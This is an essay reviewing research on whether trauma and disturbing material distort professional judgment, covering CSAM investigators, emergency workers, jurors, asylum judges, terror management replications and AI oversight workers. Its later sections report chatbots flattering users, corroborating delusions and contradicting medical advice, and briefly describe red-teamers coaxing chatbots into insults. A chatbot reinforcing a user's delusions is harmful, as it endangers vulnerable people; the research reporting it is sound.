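Time pressure could cause investigators to make mistakes that look like effects of trauma, as quotas could for moderators. If a unit made most of its errors during its busiest months, adding staff might prevent more of them than counseling would.

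### What the surveys suggest about performance

Distressed investigators are more likely to want to leave. In the study by Perez and colleagues, secondary traumatic stress correlated at 0.51 with the wish to quit or change roles. In Gullon-Scott's survey, 28% said they were likely or very likely to leave within a year, and 19% had taken at least six days of sick leave in the past six months.

Seigfried-Spellar cites backlogs of eight to 12 months at some regional laboratories, so distress could delay the discovery of evidence by causing investigators to miss work or quit, even if those who remained classified every image correctly. Distress seems more likely to lead to lost evidence this way than through careless viewing, although many people who plan to quit never do.

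Evidence about work quality is weaker. Perez and colleagues found that 43% of their investigators were highly cynical, which on their questionnaire means losing interest in the job or doubting that it matters. A cynical examiner might check less carefully. Easton and colleagues found the worst symptoms among people who coped by venting, blaming themselves or giving up on dealing with a problem (behavioral disengagement). Someone who gives up at work might also search less thoroughly.

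Yet most of the federal investigators thought they did their jobs well. Only 18% scored low on professional efficacy, a measure of whether people feel they solve problems and contribute at work. This is mildly reassuring, but confidence is a poor test of accuracy because an examiner who misses a file usually doesn't find out. Distressed people may also compensate with extra effort. In Seigfried-Spellar's survey, 85% said they at least sometimes coped with stress by working harder at home or on the job.

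Trouble concentrating is the symptom most likely to cause mistakes, and 44% of the investigators Gullon-Scott surveyed reported at least a moderate amount of it. But 45% reported at least moderate trouble sleeping, and 17% said they had attention deficit hyperactivity disorder, which makes it hard to concentrate in any job. The survey doesn't show how much of the trouble concentrating came from CSAM. In Seigfried-Spellar's study, people who worked as both investigators and examiners reported concentrating less well than those who were only examiners. Participants in both studies rated their own concentration.

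Avoidance could affect accuracy more directly, because an investigator can avoid the evidence itself. Mitchell Lema and colleagues found that 59% of the staff they surveyed often tried not to focus on any image or video for too long, and 53% often turned the sound down or off. The sound on a muted video might include a name or an accent that would help police find the child. These habits are too common to be a sign of trauma, though, and an experienced examiner may know when the sound matters.

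Shrinking the image may be a more worrying habit. People who did this had slightly more PTSD symptoms (a link of 0.12), and they could easily miss a background detail in a small picture. People who concentrated on the relevant features of an image rather than on the abuse had slightly fewer symptoms of depression and anxiety, and that technique might also improve their accuracy. Mitchell Lema and colleagues didn't check whether either habit changed what people found.

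### Where does the claim about missed evidence come from?

Statements that trauma makes these investigators work less well are easier to find than measurements supporting them. *Protecting the Protectors*, a study of British police who investigate CSAM, states that mental health problems "can interfere with work duties" and cites one earlier work for this. Even if true, the statement doesn't establish that anyone overlooked evidence, because taking sick leave also interferes with work duties.

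Strickland and colleagues write that Edelmann found in 2010 that the job harms analysts' emotional, cognitive and social functioning. The title of Edelmann's article, *Exposure to child abuse images as part of one's work: possible psychological implications*, is more cautious than that summary. The summary also refers to cognitive functioning in general, not to how many files analysts miss.

The review by Lundmark and colleagues is a better place to look for such a count. The surveys in it measured trauma symptoms, burnout, anxiety, depression, general wellbeing, job satisfaction, protectiveness toward children and plans to quit, but not accuracy. Lundmark and colleagues included only studies of wellbeing, so they would have left out a study that measured accuracy alone. A study linking distress to accuracy could still have qualified, because it would have had to measure both.

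Researchers have also rarely followed investigators over time. *Exposure to traumatic material in criminal justice analysts and investigators* (Cullen and Duran, 2026) reviewed 62 studies of a broader group that included crime analysts and forensic staff, and only two were longitudinal. Four of the 62 found no link between indirect exposure and distress. The effect of exposure on distress over the years is still uncertain, and its effect on accuracy is even less certain.

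None of this shows that traumatized investigators work as well as their colleagues. Poor sleep and concentration would probably cause some errors, especially on the ambiguous images that even healthy analysts find hard. The direction of those errors is less clear. Several analysts Strickland and colleagues interviewed had become distrustful and saw signs of abuse everywhere. If that attitude affected their classifications, they might call more innocent pictures illegal rather than miss more illegal ones.

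A police force could test this by asking a second analyst to reclassify a random sample of files without seeing the first analyst's answers, then matching the disagreements to confidential wellbeing surveys. This would expose the second analyst to more abuse material, so the sample should be no larger than necessary. It would also need to include files that the first analyst had judged harmless, because any missed evidence would be among them.

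### Those who stay

As with moderators, surveys of current staff leave out people who left because they found the work unbearable. In the survey of commanders and partner agencies, 70% said new staff could opt out after seeing some of the material, and 31% said officers could transfer without questions or penalties. Only 9% said their agency tested people's mental health before they started, so most agencies seem to find out who can cope by letting people try the work.

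This could explain why experience was almost unrelated to symptoms among the staff that Mitchell Lema and colleagues surveyed, since those who developed severe symptoms may have left. People may also get used to the material. Lundmark and colleagues cite interview studies in which most investigators found the work less stressful over time, but those interviews would have missed anyone who had already quit. In *Extraversion, neuroticism and secondary trauma in Internet child abuse investigators*, Tehrani (2016) found less secondary traumatic stress among 126 British investigators than other studies had. Better selection might explain that result, but so might better support or a different questionnaire.

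Some investigators who can't cope stay in the job anyway. One investigator told Gullon-Scott that staff who have trouble with CSAM tend to lose their careers and get little help to move into other work. In the same survey, 34% of respondents named fear of damaging their career as a barrier to seeking support. Those who fear this may also hide their symptoms from researchers, which would make the workforce look healthier than it is.

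Departures won't necessarily raise an investigative unit's average accuracy, though they might raise a moderation team's. The investigators who suffer most may be those who look longest and care most about finding the child, so losing them could make a unit both less distressed and less accurate.

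## How do trauma and strong emotion change professional judgments of risk?

Researchers have rarely compared moderators' or investigators' symptoms with the quality of their decisions, but they have done so in a few other professions. The results suggest that people with trauma symptoms may do well-practiced tasks about as well as their colleagues but see less risk when judging how much danger someone is in. Anxiety in the moment may make people see more risk. Most of these studies are small, and few had a correct answer to compare the judgments with.

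### Four simulated emergencies

*PTSD, Acute Stress, Performance and Decision-Making in Emergency Service Workers* (Regehr and LeBlanc, 2017) reviews four Canadian studies in which workers answered a questionnaire about trauma symptoms and then handled a realistic scenario from their own job. The researchers also measured the workers' anxiety and took saliva samples to track cortisol.

In one study, 84 police recruits responded to a simulated domestic dispute, projected on a screen, in which an aggressive man blocked the door before letting them reach an unresponsive woman. The simulation reacted to what the recruits said and to any use of chemical spray or a gun, and three experts scored the videos. Although 19% of the recruits had severe trauma symptoms, symptoms were almost unrelated to the experts' ratings of skill (a correlation of 0.06) or to the recruits' rank among their peers (0.08).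 The 95% interval for the correlation with skill runs from about −0.16 to 0.27, so a strong harmful effect is unlikely. Recruits with more symptoms felt more anxious during the scenario, but anxiety didn't predict performance either.

Stress affected the performance of 22 paramedics who treated a mannequin for chest pain, once in calm conditions and once with alarms at full volume, constant radio noise and an actor playing the patient's distressed partner, who challenged their decisions. Under stress, they completed as many steps on a checklist but received lower overall ratings. Their written reports left out no more than in the calm session but included more information and procedures that had not been part of the scenario. A reviewer who describes a violent video in writing might also add details that weren't in it, and a check for missing details would not catch them.

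In one study, 113 police communicators, who handle emergency calls, took a routine simulated call and then an emotional one, and did several short tests after each. In the hardest test, they saw the words "large" and "small" in large or small type and had to name the size of the type instead of reading the word. They were slower and less accurate on this test after the emotional call. Their spelling and their recall of the police alphabet ("alpha" for A) didn't get worse, which fits the laboratory finding that stress mainly impairs demanding tasks. Because the emotional call always came second, practice may have hidden some of the decline, or fatigue may have added to it.

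### Anxious workers and traumatized workers

Child protection workers make a less clear-cut judgment. In the remaining study, 96 of them each interviewed two actors for 15 minutes. One actor played the mother of a baby whose daycare provider had noticed welts, and the other played the mother of a school-age child who had reported physical abuse. Each mother was either calm or confrontational. The workers then completed two forms they already used at work, one to judge whether the child was safe and one to rate the risk of abuse.

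The p-values in the table show how often chance alone would produce a link at least that strong.

| Workers with more of this | Saw the child as being at | Form | p-value, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxiety after the first interview | More risk | Safety | 0.048 |
| Cortisol | More risk (baby only) | Risk rating | 0.01 |
| Past critical incidents at work, such as an assault or a child's death | Less risk | Risk rating | 0.013 |
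| Trauma symptoms | Less risk | Safety | 0.001 |

The result for trauma symptoms is the most convincing. Four measures, two forms and two children allow 16 comparisons, so chance alone could produce about one p-value below 0.05. A common correction for multiple comparisons requires a p-value below about 0.003, and only the link with trauma symptoms meets that threshold. The evidence that anxious workers see more risk is much weaker.

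In *Stress Responses and Decision Making in Child Protection Workers*, Leblanc, Regehr and colleagues (2012) found that confrontational parents made the workers more anxious. In the first interview, when stress was highest, workers also rated the risk higher if the parent was confrontational. Anxiety may not have caused the higher ratings, because a parent's hostility may be a real warning sign, and a worker could reasonably feel more anxious and see more danger. But in the second interview, when workers were calmer, the parent's manner did not affect their ratings. This suggests that stress made hostility seem more significant, though a single contrast between two interviews could be due to chance.

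Accounts of the study's findings also differ somewhat. *The influence of clinicians’ previous trauma exposure on their assessment* (Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues, 2010) covers the same workers, and a published summary of that paper links increased stress to a lower chance of judging a child at risk. The stress in the summary may be something other than anxiety during the interview, but the discrepancy is another reason not to rely heavily on the anxiety result.

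If both shifts are real, they could cancel out in an office's average. Suppose anxious workers consider 60 of every 100 children unsafe, traumatized workers 40 and everyone else 50. An office with equal numbers of anxious and traumatized workers would average 50, so a manager who looked only at the average would see nothing wrong. Yet a child's chance of getting protection would depend on which worker took the case. Telling everyone to be more cautious would bring the traumatized workers closer to 50 but move the anxious ones further above it. Waiting a day might help someone who was shaken by an interview, but probably not someone who has had symptoms for months.

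Workers with more trauma symptoms also tended to be more anxious during the interviews (0.31), so their anxiety may have partly offset a tendency to see less risk.

### Which workers were right?

Nobody knows whose ratings were most accurate, because the mothers were actors and there were no real children whose safety the researchers could check. The traumatized workers rated the risk lower, so if most child protection workers overestimate danger, they may have been the most accurate. Workers who had been through more critical incidents also rated the risk lower, and they may have learned from experience which families turn out to be safe. A wrong rating can leave a child with a violent parent or break up a family for no reason.

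Regehr and LeBlanc suggest that traumatized workers may have become used to tragedy, which would raise their decision threshold, much as repeated exposure to violence may do. Or they may filter out information that points to danger, which would lower their sensitivity. The study can't distinguish these explanations because each worker assessed only two families, and neither had a known outcome.

A later study, *Suicide Risk Assessments*, looked for a similar shift in assessments of suicide risk. Regehr, LeBlanc and colleagues asked 34 experienced social workers and 37 final-year students to interview two actors. One played Karolina, a young woman in crisis, and the other played Margaret, a depressed middle-aged woman with a violent partner. Participants decided whether each woman needed to go to the hospital, then scored her on two scales of suicide risk and one of depression.

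Participants with more trauma symptoms scored Karolina lower on one of the suicide scales (−0.32) and Margaret lower on both (−0.24 and −0.25). Burnout and everyday stress were not reliably related to any of the scores. The researchers tested 30 possible links and found these three, while chance alone would produce one or two. Chance is a less likely explanation because all three involved trauma symptoms and were in the same direction as in the child protection study.

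Even so, a lower score did not clearly lead to a different decision. Trauma symptoms did not reliably predict whether participants would have sent Karolina to the hospital (30% would have) or Margaret (63%). Age may also explain part of the result for Karolina. Students were less likely than experienced workers to think Karolina needed the hospital, and they reported somewhat more trauma symptoms, although the difference in symptoms was not reliable.

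The actors revealed information only in response to questions, so traumatized participants may have given lower scores because they avoided asking about suicide.

Professional judgments of risk vary widely even without trauma. Regehr and colleagues cite a study in which psychiatrists and nurses rated the same patient's risk anywhere from 25% to 100%. When they assessed the case again later, 42% of the psychiatrists and 78% of the nurses gave a significantly different rating. By comparison, a correlation of −0.32 means trauma symptoms account for about a tenth of the variation in scores.

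### Gruesome photographs and mock jurors

Experiments on jurors partly avoid the problem of not knowing the right answer. A photograph of a wound can show how badly someone was hurt, but it is often weak evidence of who did it. If a more upsetting version of the same photograph leads to more guilty verdicts, something other than the evidence must have influenced the jurors.

van Doorn, Hoek and van Wingerden (2025), in *Gore, gut feelings, and guilt*, describe two experiments of this kind by the psychologist Jessica Salerno, with 193 and 354 people. Those who saw gruesome photographs in color were more likely to convict than those who saw the same photographs in black and white. They also felt more disgust, which statistically explained the difference. As CONCEPT Professional Training's *Disgust Reactions from Color Photographs Make Jurors More Conviction Prone* points out, both versions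 contained the same information relevant to the verdict.

Gruesome photographs have a small average effect on convictions. A 2018 meta-analysis by Grady and colleagues, which van Doorn and colleagues summarize, found that they led to somewhat more convictions than neutral photographs did. The difference was larger when the comparison group saw no photographs, so part of the effect seems to come from seeing any picture of the crime, even a neutral one.

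Van Doorn and colleagues reviewed nine experiments to find out which emotions were responsible. Six tested disgust, and in three of those it helped explain the verdicts. The reviewers give these three more weight because they had better samples, and conclude that disgust matters more than fear, sadness or anger. But the case for disgust depends heavily on the work of one researcher, Salerno. Two of the three experiments are hers, and hers were the only ones of the nine with at least 50 people in each condition.

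Distressing evidence can also change how much proof people demand without changing their verdicts. *Jurors' Perception of Violence* (Bornstein and Nemeth, 1999) describes an experiment by Kassin and Garfield in which some people watched a one-minute video of a stabbed man's body before reading about a murder trial. Those who believed the video showed the crime on trial were no more likely than the others to convict or to think the defendant guilty, but they gave a lower figure for how certain a juror should be before convicting. People who thought the same video showed a different crime did not give a lower figure. This is unusually direct evidence of a lower decision threshold, and it suggests that the cause was the footage's connection to the case rather than general shock.

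Disturbing testimony has mixed effects too. *Victim impact statements limit the effects of perspective taking on juror decisions* summarizes a meta-analysis on statements in which victims or their families describe the harm a crime did. These statements led to harsher sentences in five of seven experiments, but to more death penalty decisions in only seven of 24.

Nearly all these participants were volunteers who knew that nobody would go to prison. Van Doorn and colleagues think real trials may provoke stronger emotions, although discussion among jurors could reduce the influence of those emotions. The volunteers saw gruesome evidence once, whereas some officials hear about violence every day.

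### Judges who hear about torture every day

*The Complexity of Determining Refugeehood* (Rousseau, Crépeau and colleagues, 2002) examined 40 cases from Canada's refugee board. At the time, most board members heard two asylum claims a day for three weeks, then spent a week writing decisions. Many claims involved torture, rape or armed attacks. The researchers concluded that members sometimes coped by avoiding the subject, treating extreme events as normal or losing their tempers.

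One claimant's file included photographs of cigarette burns all over his body and a health professional's report based on six interviews. A board member had to read the report for the first time during the hearing. The chair mentioned being a smoker, apparently to play down the burns. In another case, soldiers had raped a Congolese woman, but the board didn't ask about the rape. It rejected her claim because of a contradiction about when she had noticed her brother-in-law in the vehicle she escaped in.

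These decisions look poor, but the study can't show that distress caused them. Lawyers and health workers chose the cases, and Rousseau and colleagues included only refusals that someone involved had strongly disputed. They inferred the members' emotional reactions from files and recordings rather than measuring them. Prejudice, poor training or ignorance of how trauma affects memory could have produced the same behavior. *Non-clinicians’ judgments about asylum seekers’ mental health* cites the study as evidence that avoidance harmed members' decisions, but calls for quantitative research on the question.

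Lustig, Delucchi and colleagues (2008), in *Burnout and Stress Among United States Immigration Judges*, surveyed 96 of the country's 212 immigration judges. The judges averaged 55.6 out of 100 for burnout from work in general, while averages for groups such as prison wardens and hospital doctors in an earlier study ranged from 26.4 to 44.7. Their burnout from dealing with asylum seekers averaged 42.6, within that range, and their symptoms of secondary traumatic stress were mild to modest. Long hours and heavy caseloads may therefore wear these judges down more than asylum seekers' stories do.

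Lustig and colleagues did not know whether burnout affected the judges' decisions, but they thought it could in either direction. A cynical judge might doubt honest applicants, while an exhausted one might miss the flaws in a false story. A simple comparison of burnt-out judges with their colleagues could mislead, because women reported much more burnout than men and an earlier study had found that female judges granted asylum more often. Burnt-out judges could therefore grant asylum more often even if burnout had no effect.

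In an experiment reported in *Perceived Credibility of Asylum Claimants* (2025), 128 people played asylum officials and watched a mock interview. Those who felt anger, sadness, disgust or compassion found the asylum seeker more credible than those who felt nothing did. If feeling nothing causes disbelief, an official who has stopped reacting to accounts of torture might wrongly reject more claims. But disbelief could also cause the lack of feeling, because people who doubt a story have less reason to be upset by it.

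### Do drilled tasks hold up better?

Regehr and LeBlanc found no evidence that trauma symptoms directly affect emergency workers' overall performance on tasks for which they are highly trained, but thought the symptoms might affect judgments of risk. Van Doorn and colleagues describe a theory that would explain this pattern, in which emotion has little influence when people know exactly what information they need and more when they have to search openly for an answer. By this reasoning, distress would affect a moderator less when they check a video for a banned logo than when they decide whether a threat is serious.

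However, communicators with more trauma symptoms made more mistakes with the police alphabet, one of the most thoroughly drilled tasks, after the emotional call (0.21). This could be a coincidence, since testing four skills after each of two calls gives roughly a one-in-three chance of at least one false positive. Stress has also made paramedics worse at calculating drug doses, another task they train for.

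Small samples may also have exaggerated the contrast. The correlations between trauma symptoms and the paramedics' performance were not statistically significant, but they were at least 0.30, about as strong as those in the suicide study. With only 22 paramedics, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.42 to be significant. Reliably detecting a correlation of 0.30 would take about 85 people.

The main remaining evidence that drilled tasks hold up comes from the police recruits. They had served for an average of only nine weeks, so they were hardly experts, and the scenario required judgment as well as routine skills.

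The studies also measured different outcomes. Experts scored how well the recruits performed, while the child protection study recorded only how much risk the workers saw. The researchers could have missed a shift in the recruits' thresholds if it didn't lower their scores. Regehr and LeBlanc cite research in which anxious police officers were more inclined to shoot, so a threshold can shift even in a task that officers practice.

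A fairer test would give the same people both kinds of task and score both tasks the same way. A company could ask its moderators to judge posts with agreed answers, some covered by a simple rule and others requiring interpretation. If the theory is right, moderators with more trauma symptoms should do about as well as their colleagues on the simple posts but differ from them on the posts that require interpretation.

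## Can an idea disturb a reader enough to distort judgment?

Gruesome photographs and accounts of torture upset people by showing them harm that someone has suffered. An abstract argument can also upset people, for instance by giving them reason to think that humanity will soon die out. One of Paul Christiano's worries about amplification trees involves a disturbing thought experiment. Such ideas clearly distress some readers, but there is much less evidence that they distort the judgment of people who were well beforehand.

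### When the reader is the one harmed

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk of harm from spreading true information. Often the danger is that someone will use the information against others, as with the genetic sequence of a deadly germ, but sometimes the information harms the person who learns it.

An idea may harm only a reader's mood or motivation. Bostrom imagines a dying mother whose son has been killed in a distant war. If a letter brings her the news before she dies, she will spend her last days in despair rather than die in peace. Bostrom calls this a disappointment hazard. A mindset hazard is a lasting change for the worse in a person's basic attitude. Learning too much about the dark side of human motives might make someone cynical, and Nietzsche warned that too much history could sap people's zest for life.

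Other information damages reasoning. Bostrom's example of a biasing hazard is an experiment in which people watched a wheel of fortune spin and then estimated the number of countries in Africa. Those who saw a higher number gave higher estimates, although the number was obviously irrelevant. In an ideological hazard, information causes harm by combining with a false belief. For example, someone who trusts every word of a scripture could be harmed by learning that it tells people to drink seawater.

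The mother may reason well in her grief, and the wheel presumably caused no distress, so these examples give little reason to think that distress itself causes bad reasoning. The mindset hazard comes closest to giving one, since a cynical reviewer might misjudge why someone posted a video. Bostrom catalogued possible harms and did not try to estimate how common or serious they are.

Bostrom's definition leaves out false information, but a mistaken prediction of doom may upset a reader who believes it as much as a correct one would. He also notes that a vivid description can set off psychological processes that dry prose would not, a risk he calls an evocation hazard.

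### Twenty-two judges and two questions about death

The best-known experiments on existential themes come from terror management theory. According to this theory, people's cultural values protect them from the fear of death, so a reminder of death makes them defend those values more strongly.

*Evidence For Terror Management Theory* (Rosenblatt, Greenberg and colleagues, 1989) tested this on 22 American municipal judges, who filled in questionnaires and then set bail for a hypothetical woman charged with prostitution. Half of them also wrote about what would happen to them as they died and how the thought made them feel. These judges set bail at $455 on average, while the others set it at an average of $50.

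In a second experiment, with students, only those who disapproved of prostitution became harsher. They set an average bail of $414 after writing about death, compared with $78 for similar students who did not write about it. In a third experiment, students reminded of death recommended a larger reward for a woman who had helped police catch a mugger. The reminder therefore seemed to strengthen people's existing values rather than make them generally severe.

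Rosenblatt and colleagues found no reliable difference in mood between people who had written about death and those who had not. If the effect is real, writing about death can impair judgment without causing noticeable distress, and a company that only asked reviewers how they felt would miss the impairment.

Later researchers have had trouble reproducing these results. *Not so terrifying after all?* (Treger, Benau and Timko, 2023) reports five failed attempts, two of which reused the bail task with people recruited online.

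| Experiment | People | Average bail after writing about death | Average bail in comparison group | Reliable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rosenblatt and colleagues, judges | 22 | $455 | $50 | Yes |
| Rosenblatt and colleagues, students | 51 | $283 | $132 | Yes |
| Treger and colleagues, first study | 203 | $383 | $328 | No |
| Treger and colleagues, second study | 103 | $244 | $321 | No |

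The first study by Treger and colleagues also tested whether thinking about human extinction affects judgments about bail. Some people in the comparison group wrote about all human life suddenly ending, others about losing all their friends and family, and others about dental pain. Their answers about bail did not differ reliably. But only 47 people wrote about extinction and 41 about dental pain, so the researchers could easily have missed a difference of less than about 0.6 standard deviations.

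A much larger test, Many Labs 4, involved 21 laboratories and more than 2,000 people. In an explanation published by the Center for Open Science, the team said it wanted to find out whether replications fail because the people running them lack expertise. Some laboratories therefore followed a procedure developed with the original researchers, while others designed their own. Participants wrote about death or a neutral topic, then gave their opinions of a pro-American and an anti-American author. Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues report in *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science* that the reminder of death strengthened the preference for the pro-American author by only 0.07 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.03 to 0.17. The difference between the two groups of judges in 1989 was roughly 0.9.

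### What the theory's defenders say

Three defenders of the theory, including its co-originator Tom Pyszczynski, objected that the Many Labs 4 team had departed from its own plan, which they read as requiring at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the smaller laboratories, the effect was statistically significant. Hoogeveen and colleagues then reanalyzed the data using 45 combinations of rules about which people and laboratories to include. Most of these analyses favored no effect, so the defenders' result seems to depend on a few particular choices.

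Defenders also argue that the details of the procedure matter. In the view Treger and colleagues describe, people at first push thoughts of death out of mind, and their judgments change only after a delay of a few minutes. *Registered Replication Report*, a project with 3,447 people in 11 countries, tested part of this account. Writing about death brought death to mind, but most strongly when there was no delay. This is evidence against the proposed delay, though the project did not test whether judgments changed.

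A short writing exercise may also be too weak to disturb people. Treger and colleagues acknowledge that online recruitment might explain their results. They also paid participants in the first two studies only 35 cents each, which may not have been enough to make them think hard about dying.

The published experiments as a whole are hard to interpret because journals prefer positive results. *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025) applied several methods of correcting for this preference to more than 600 studies and got conflicting results. It concludes that some of the effects are real but many may be spurious, and advises researchers to plan for a correlation of 0.18. A simple experiment would need about 240 people to detect an effect of that size reliably, more than ten times the number of judges in the original experiment. Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025)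 is more dismissive, and suggests that the review may put an end to terror management theory, whose experiments were already attracting less interest.

Schindler, Hilgard and colleagues (2022) found a similar problem with the narrower claim that people reminded of death conform more to whatever social norm is on their minds (*Do Salient Social Norms Moderate Mortality Salience Effects?*). The average effect was 0.34 before correction and between −0.36 and 0.15 afterward. So a brief reminder of death probably changes most people's judgments slightly or not at all.

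### Fear of extinction and AI catastrophe

According to DW's *American apocalypse* (2026), a third of the people in an American survey thought the world would end in their lifetimes, and such beliefs affected their sense of agency in the face of war or climate change. Some meant human extinction and others meant the collapse of civilization. Feeling powerless might make a person less willing to act, but it doesn't show that they would misjudge evidence.

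Estimates of how many people are distressed about AI vary widely. *Existential anxiety about artificial intelligence (AI)* surveyed 300 people and reports that 96% feared death and 93% were anxious about meaninglessness. But one survey statement, "I often think about death, and this causes me anxiety," doesn't mention AI, so people could agree with it for many other reasons. PsyPost's *Most Americans don't fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* describes a study by Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano that found much less distress.

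*Understanding Risk and Dependency in AI Chatbot Use from User Discourse* (2026) describes a young person who read experts' warnings about AI and extinction and began to panic about the future, fear for their family and feel that life had lost its meaning. They found the experience exhausting and destabilizing. Another user felt that AI and social media had damaged their mental health, gave up both and slowly rebuilt a routine of exercise, schoolwork and seeing people. Neither account includes a test of the person's judgment, and people who read the same warnings and felt fine had little reason to post about it.

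Temperament probably explains part of the difference between readers. *Artificial intelligence anxiety*, a psychiatric review, links existential fear of AI to a habit of expecting catastrophe and low tolerance of uncertainty. It adds that imagined scenarios and experts' warnings can strengthen the fear even in people who have had no bad experience with AI. Researchers don't appear to have run comparable studies on the idea that we live in a computer simulation.

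### Patients who talked to chatbots for hours

In 2025 and 2026, clinicians described patients whose delusions seemed to grow during long conversations with chatbots, a pattern some call AI psychosis. These are the most serious reports of text destabilizing people, but in the best-described cases the patients already had other problems.

*Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026) describes a man in his 30s who arrived at an emergency department after a week of increasingly disturbed behavior. His chatbot appeared to support his delusions and contradict medical advice, but Shah and Morrin attributed the episode itself to substance use.

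*Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure* (Palaniyappan and Krishnadas, 2026) describes a 19-year-old with a history of social anxiety who believed that online media contained coded messages for him. He avoided drinking water in case it dissolved the messages. Doctors diagnosed psychosis and prescribed medication. Six weeks later he had improved little, and he was spending most evenings alone with a chatbot, up from a few hours of games and social media. The conversations may have slowed his recovery, but he was already withdrawn and delusional when he entered treatment.

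The concern in both men's cases is that the chatbot agreed with beliefs a friend might have questioned. Neither man seems to have become ill because he read a frightening idea. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that delusional thinking develops when a person with existing vulnerabilities intensively uses a chatbot that tends to flatter users and make things up. Treuer and Incze (2026), in *Chatbot relational dependence and psychosis risk*, expect psychotic symptoms only in rare cases among vulnerable people.

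Lost sleep and isolation could cause some of the harm, whatever the conversation is about. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* names both as risk factors for psychosis that chatbot use may worsen, partly because a chatbot is available all night. Someone who argues with a chatbot about the end of the world until 5 a.m. for two weeks may become unwell mainly from lack of sleep. Psychosis can also lead to chatbot use, since people in its early stages often withdraw from others and might turn to a chatbot for company.

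The evidence is too limited to say how much each factor contributes. Of the seven articles on AI psychosis in the scoping review, six were conceptual. In the seventh, Yeung and colleagues tested chatbots with simulated users whose statements became increasingly delusional. The chatbots reinforced the delusions to varying degrees, especially when the users only hinted at them. This is a reason to worry about how chatbots respond, but the study could not show effects on health because it included no real users.

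*Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* lists many reports in a table of cases, but at least two of the entries are a commentary and a review of other research rather than cases. The commentary's entry includes a note that nobody had systematically measured how much people used the chatbots. Clinicians also see only the people who become ill, so their reports can't show how often heavy users stay well.

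### Careful readers and rare readers

There is still a good argument that ideas can unsettle careful people. A police analyst can often classify material after shrinking the image or turning off the sound, but a reader has to think an argument through to judge it, and careful readers do so most thoroughly. If the argument seems sound, remembering that it is only words doesn't help, because the reader now has a reason to be afraid. Bostrom warns that knowing about human biases can give people clever ways to dismiss inconvenient facts. A clever reader might therefore be better at defending a frightening conclusion than at finding the mistake in it. People afraid of spiders also reasoned worse about spiders, so fear can interfere with thinking about its cause.

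The evidence that text rarely does more than upset people briefly is stronger, at least for typical readers. The original terror management experiments found no change in mood after people described their own deaths, and the replications mostly found no change in judgment either. The people closest to the London bombings reasoned best about terrorism, although they had much more to fear than someone reading an essay. A reader can also put a text down, discuss it with a friend and come back to it the next day.

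These experiments reveal much less about readers who have rare, severe reactions. Suppose that one person in 500 would react to the idea of extinction badly enough to make serious mistakes. There is a 91% chance that the 47 people who wrote about extinction for Treger and colleagues included no such person. In Many Labs 4, roughly 1,100 people wrote about their own deaths. At the same rate, about two of them would have reacted that badly, too few to noticeably change the average. Researchers would have a better chance of finding such people by following individuals over time and recording their sleep, psychiatric history and the accuracy of their answers before and after they read something disturbing.

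## Who meets disturbing material in AI oversight today?

Overseers of AI systems may have to read a racist tirade or a plan for a murder and decide whether a model should have written it. They do this in four main jobs. Labelers sort text and images into categories that models learn from. Raters score or compare models' answers. Red-teamers try to provoke a model into dangerous or offensive behavior so that its developers can fix it. Log reviewers read records of users' conversations with a model or of a model's actions during a task. No published study appears to have tested whether distress makes people in these jobs less accurate.

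Content moderation, data labeling and red-teaming are often done by the same people. For *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) surveyed 67 people in the summer of 2023, including 51 who moderated content, 36 who labeled data and nine who red-teamed. Twenty-five did more than one of these jobs, so it can be hard to tell which job caused a worker's symptoms.

### Labelers and raters

Abdelkadir and colleagues recount that Kenyan workers at the outsourcing company Sama labeled descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence that OpenAI had sent for ChatGPT's safety screening. People also encounter disturbing material in work unrelated to safety. According to Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025), people have to sort and annotate material before a model can learn to write autopsy reports.

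The amount of disturbing material that workers see varies widely. Brookings' *Reimagining the future of data and AI labor in the Global South* describes data workers who get through 1,000 cases in a shift, though not every case is disturbing. *STEMTOX* (2025) gave its labelers only 50 toxic memes a day. Many labelers see nothing horrific. This was true of nearly all the labelers and support staff whom Gauthier and colleagues compared with moderators.

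Some labelers choose between "harmful" and "not harmful", while others make finer distinctions. For *Directed Social Regard* (2026), four part-time workers read potentially toxic texts for about 20 hours a week over eight weeks. They used sliders to rate, for example, whether a text presented someone as harmful or helpful.

These judgments depend on who makes them. In a workshop described in *Queering the Audits* (2026), participants said that labelers unfamiliar with queer culture mark drag performances as harmful but pass equivalent heterosexual content. The judgments also depend on what the labeler is thinking about. *Activating the Annotator* (2026) reports that people gave higher harm ratings when researchers prompted them to draw on their own experience. The average for one group of items rose from 2.53 to 3.33. Neither rating is clearly correct, so it is hard to tell when a distressed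 labeler has made a mistake.

A rater has to judge the answer rather than its subject. A detailed account of a massacre may be the better answer to a history question, even if it is unpleasant to read. There seem to be no published figures on how often raters see disturbing answers. The frequency presumably depends on the task, since someone who rates computer code may never see one.

### Red-teamers

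A red-teamer writes prompts until the model produces something harmful, records how it happened and how bad the result was, then starts again. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) calls this interactional labor, because the tester helps create the material instead of only viewing it. One red-teamer told Zhang and colleagues about reading white supremacist blogs to learn how people talk there. Of their nine red-teamers, eight dealt with hate speech and eight with self-harm.

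Pendse and colleagues argue that taking part can be more damaging than watching. They cite studies in which American veterans who had killed someone in war had more PTSD symptoms than other veterans with similar exposure to violence. This comparison is weak because typing a prompt is very different from killing a person. A closer comparison is an experiment in which volunteers gave electric shocks to a virtual learner. The volunteers showed physical signs of stress even though they knew she wasn't real. Their reaction was milder when they communicated with her only by text.

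Guilt may matter as well as shock. Zhang and colleagues found that the better people were at getting a model to produce harmful output, the worse they could feel about themselves. The finding comes from interviews, so it doesn't show how common the feeling is.

The most detailed measurements come from Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*. They asked 20 South Koreans from regional universities, which many people there look down on, to spend 45 minutes getting chatbots to insult people like them. One participant had a chatbot play a parent who mocks a tutor's degree after an interview. Of the 82 attempts participants made, 52 succeeded.

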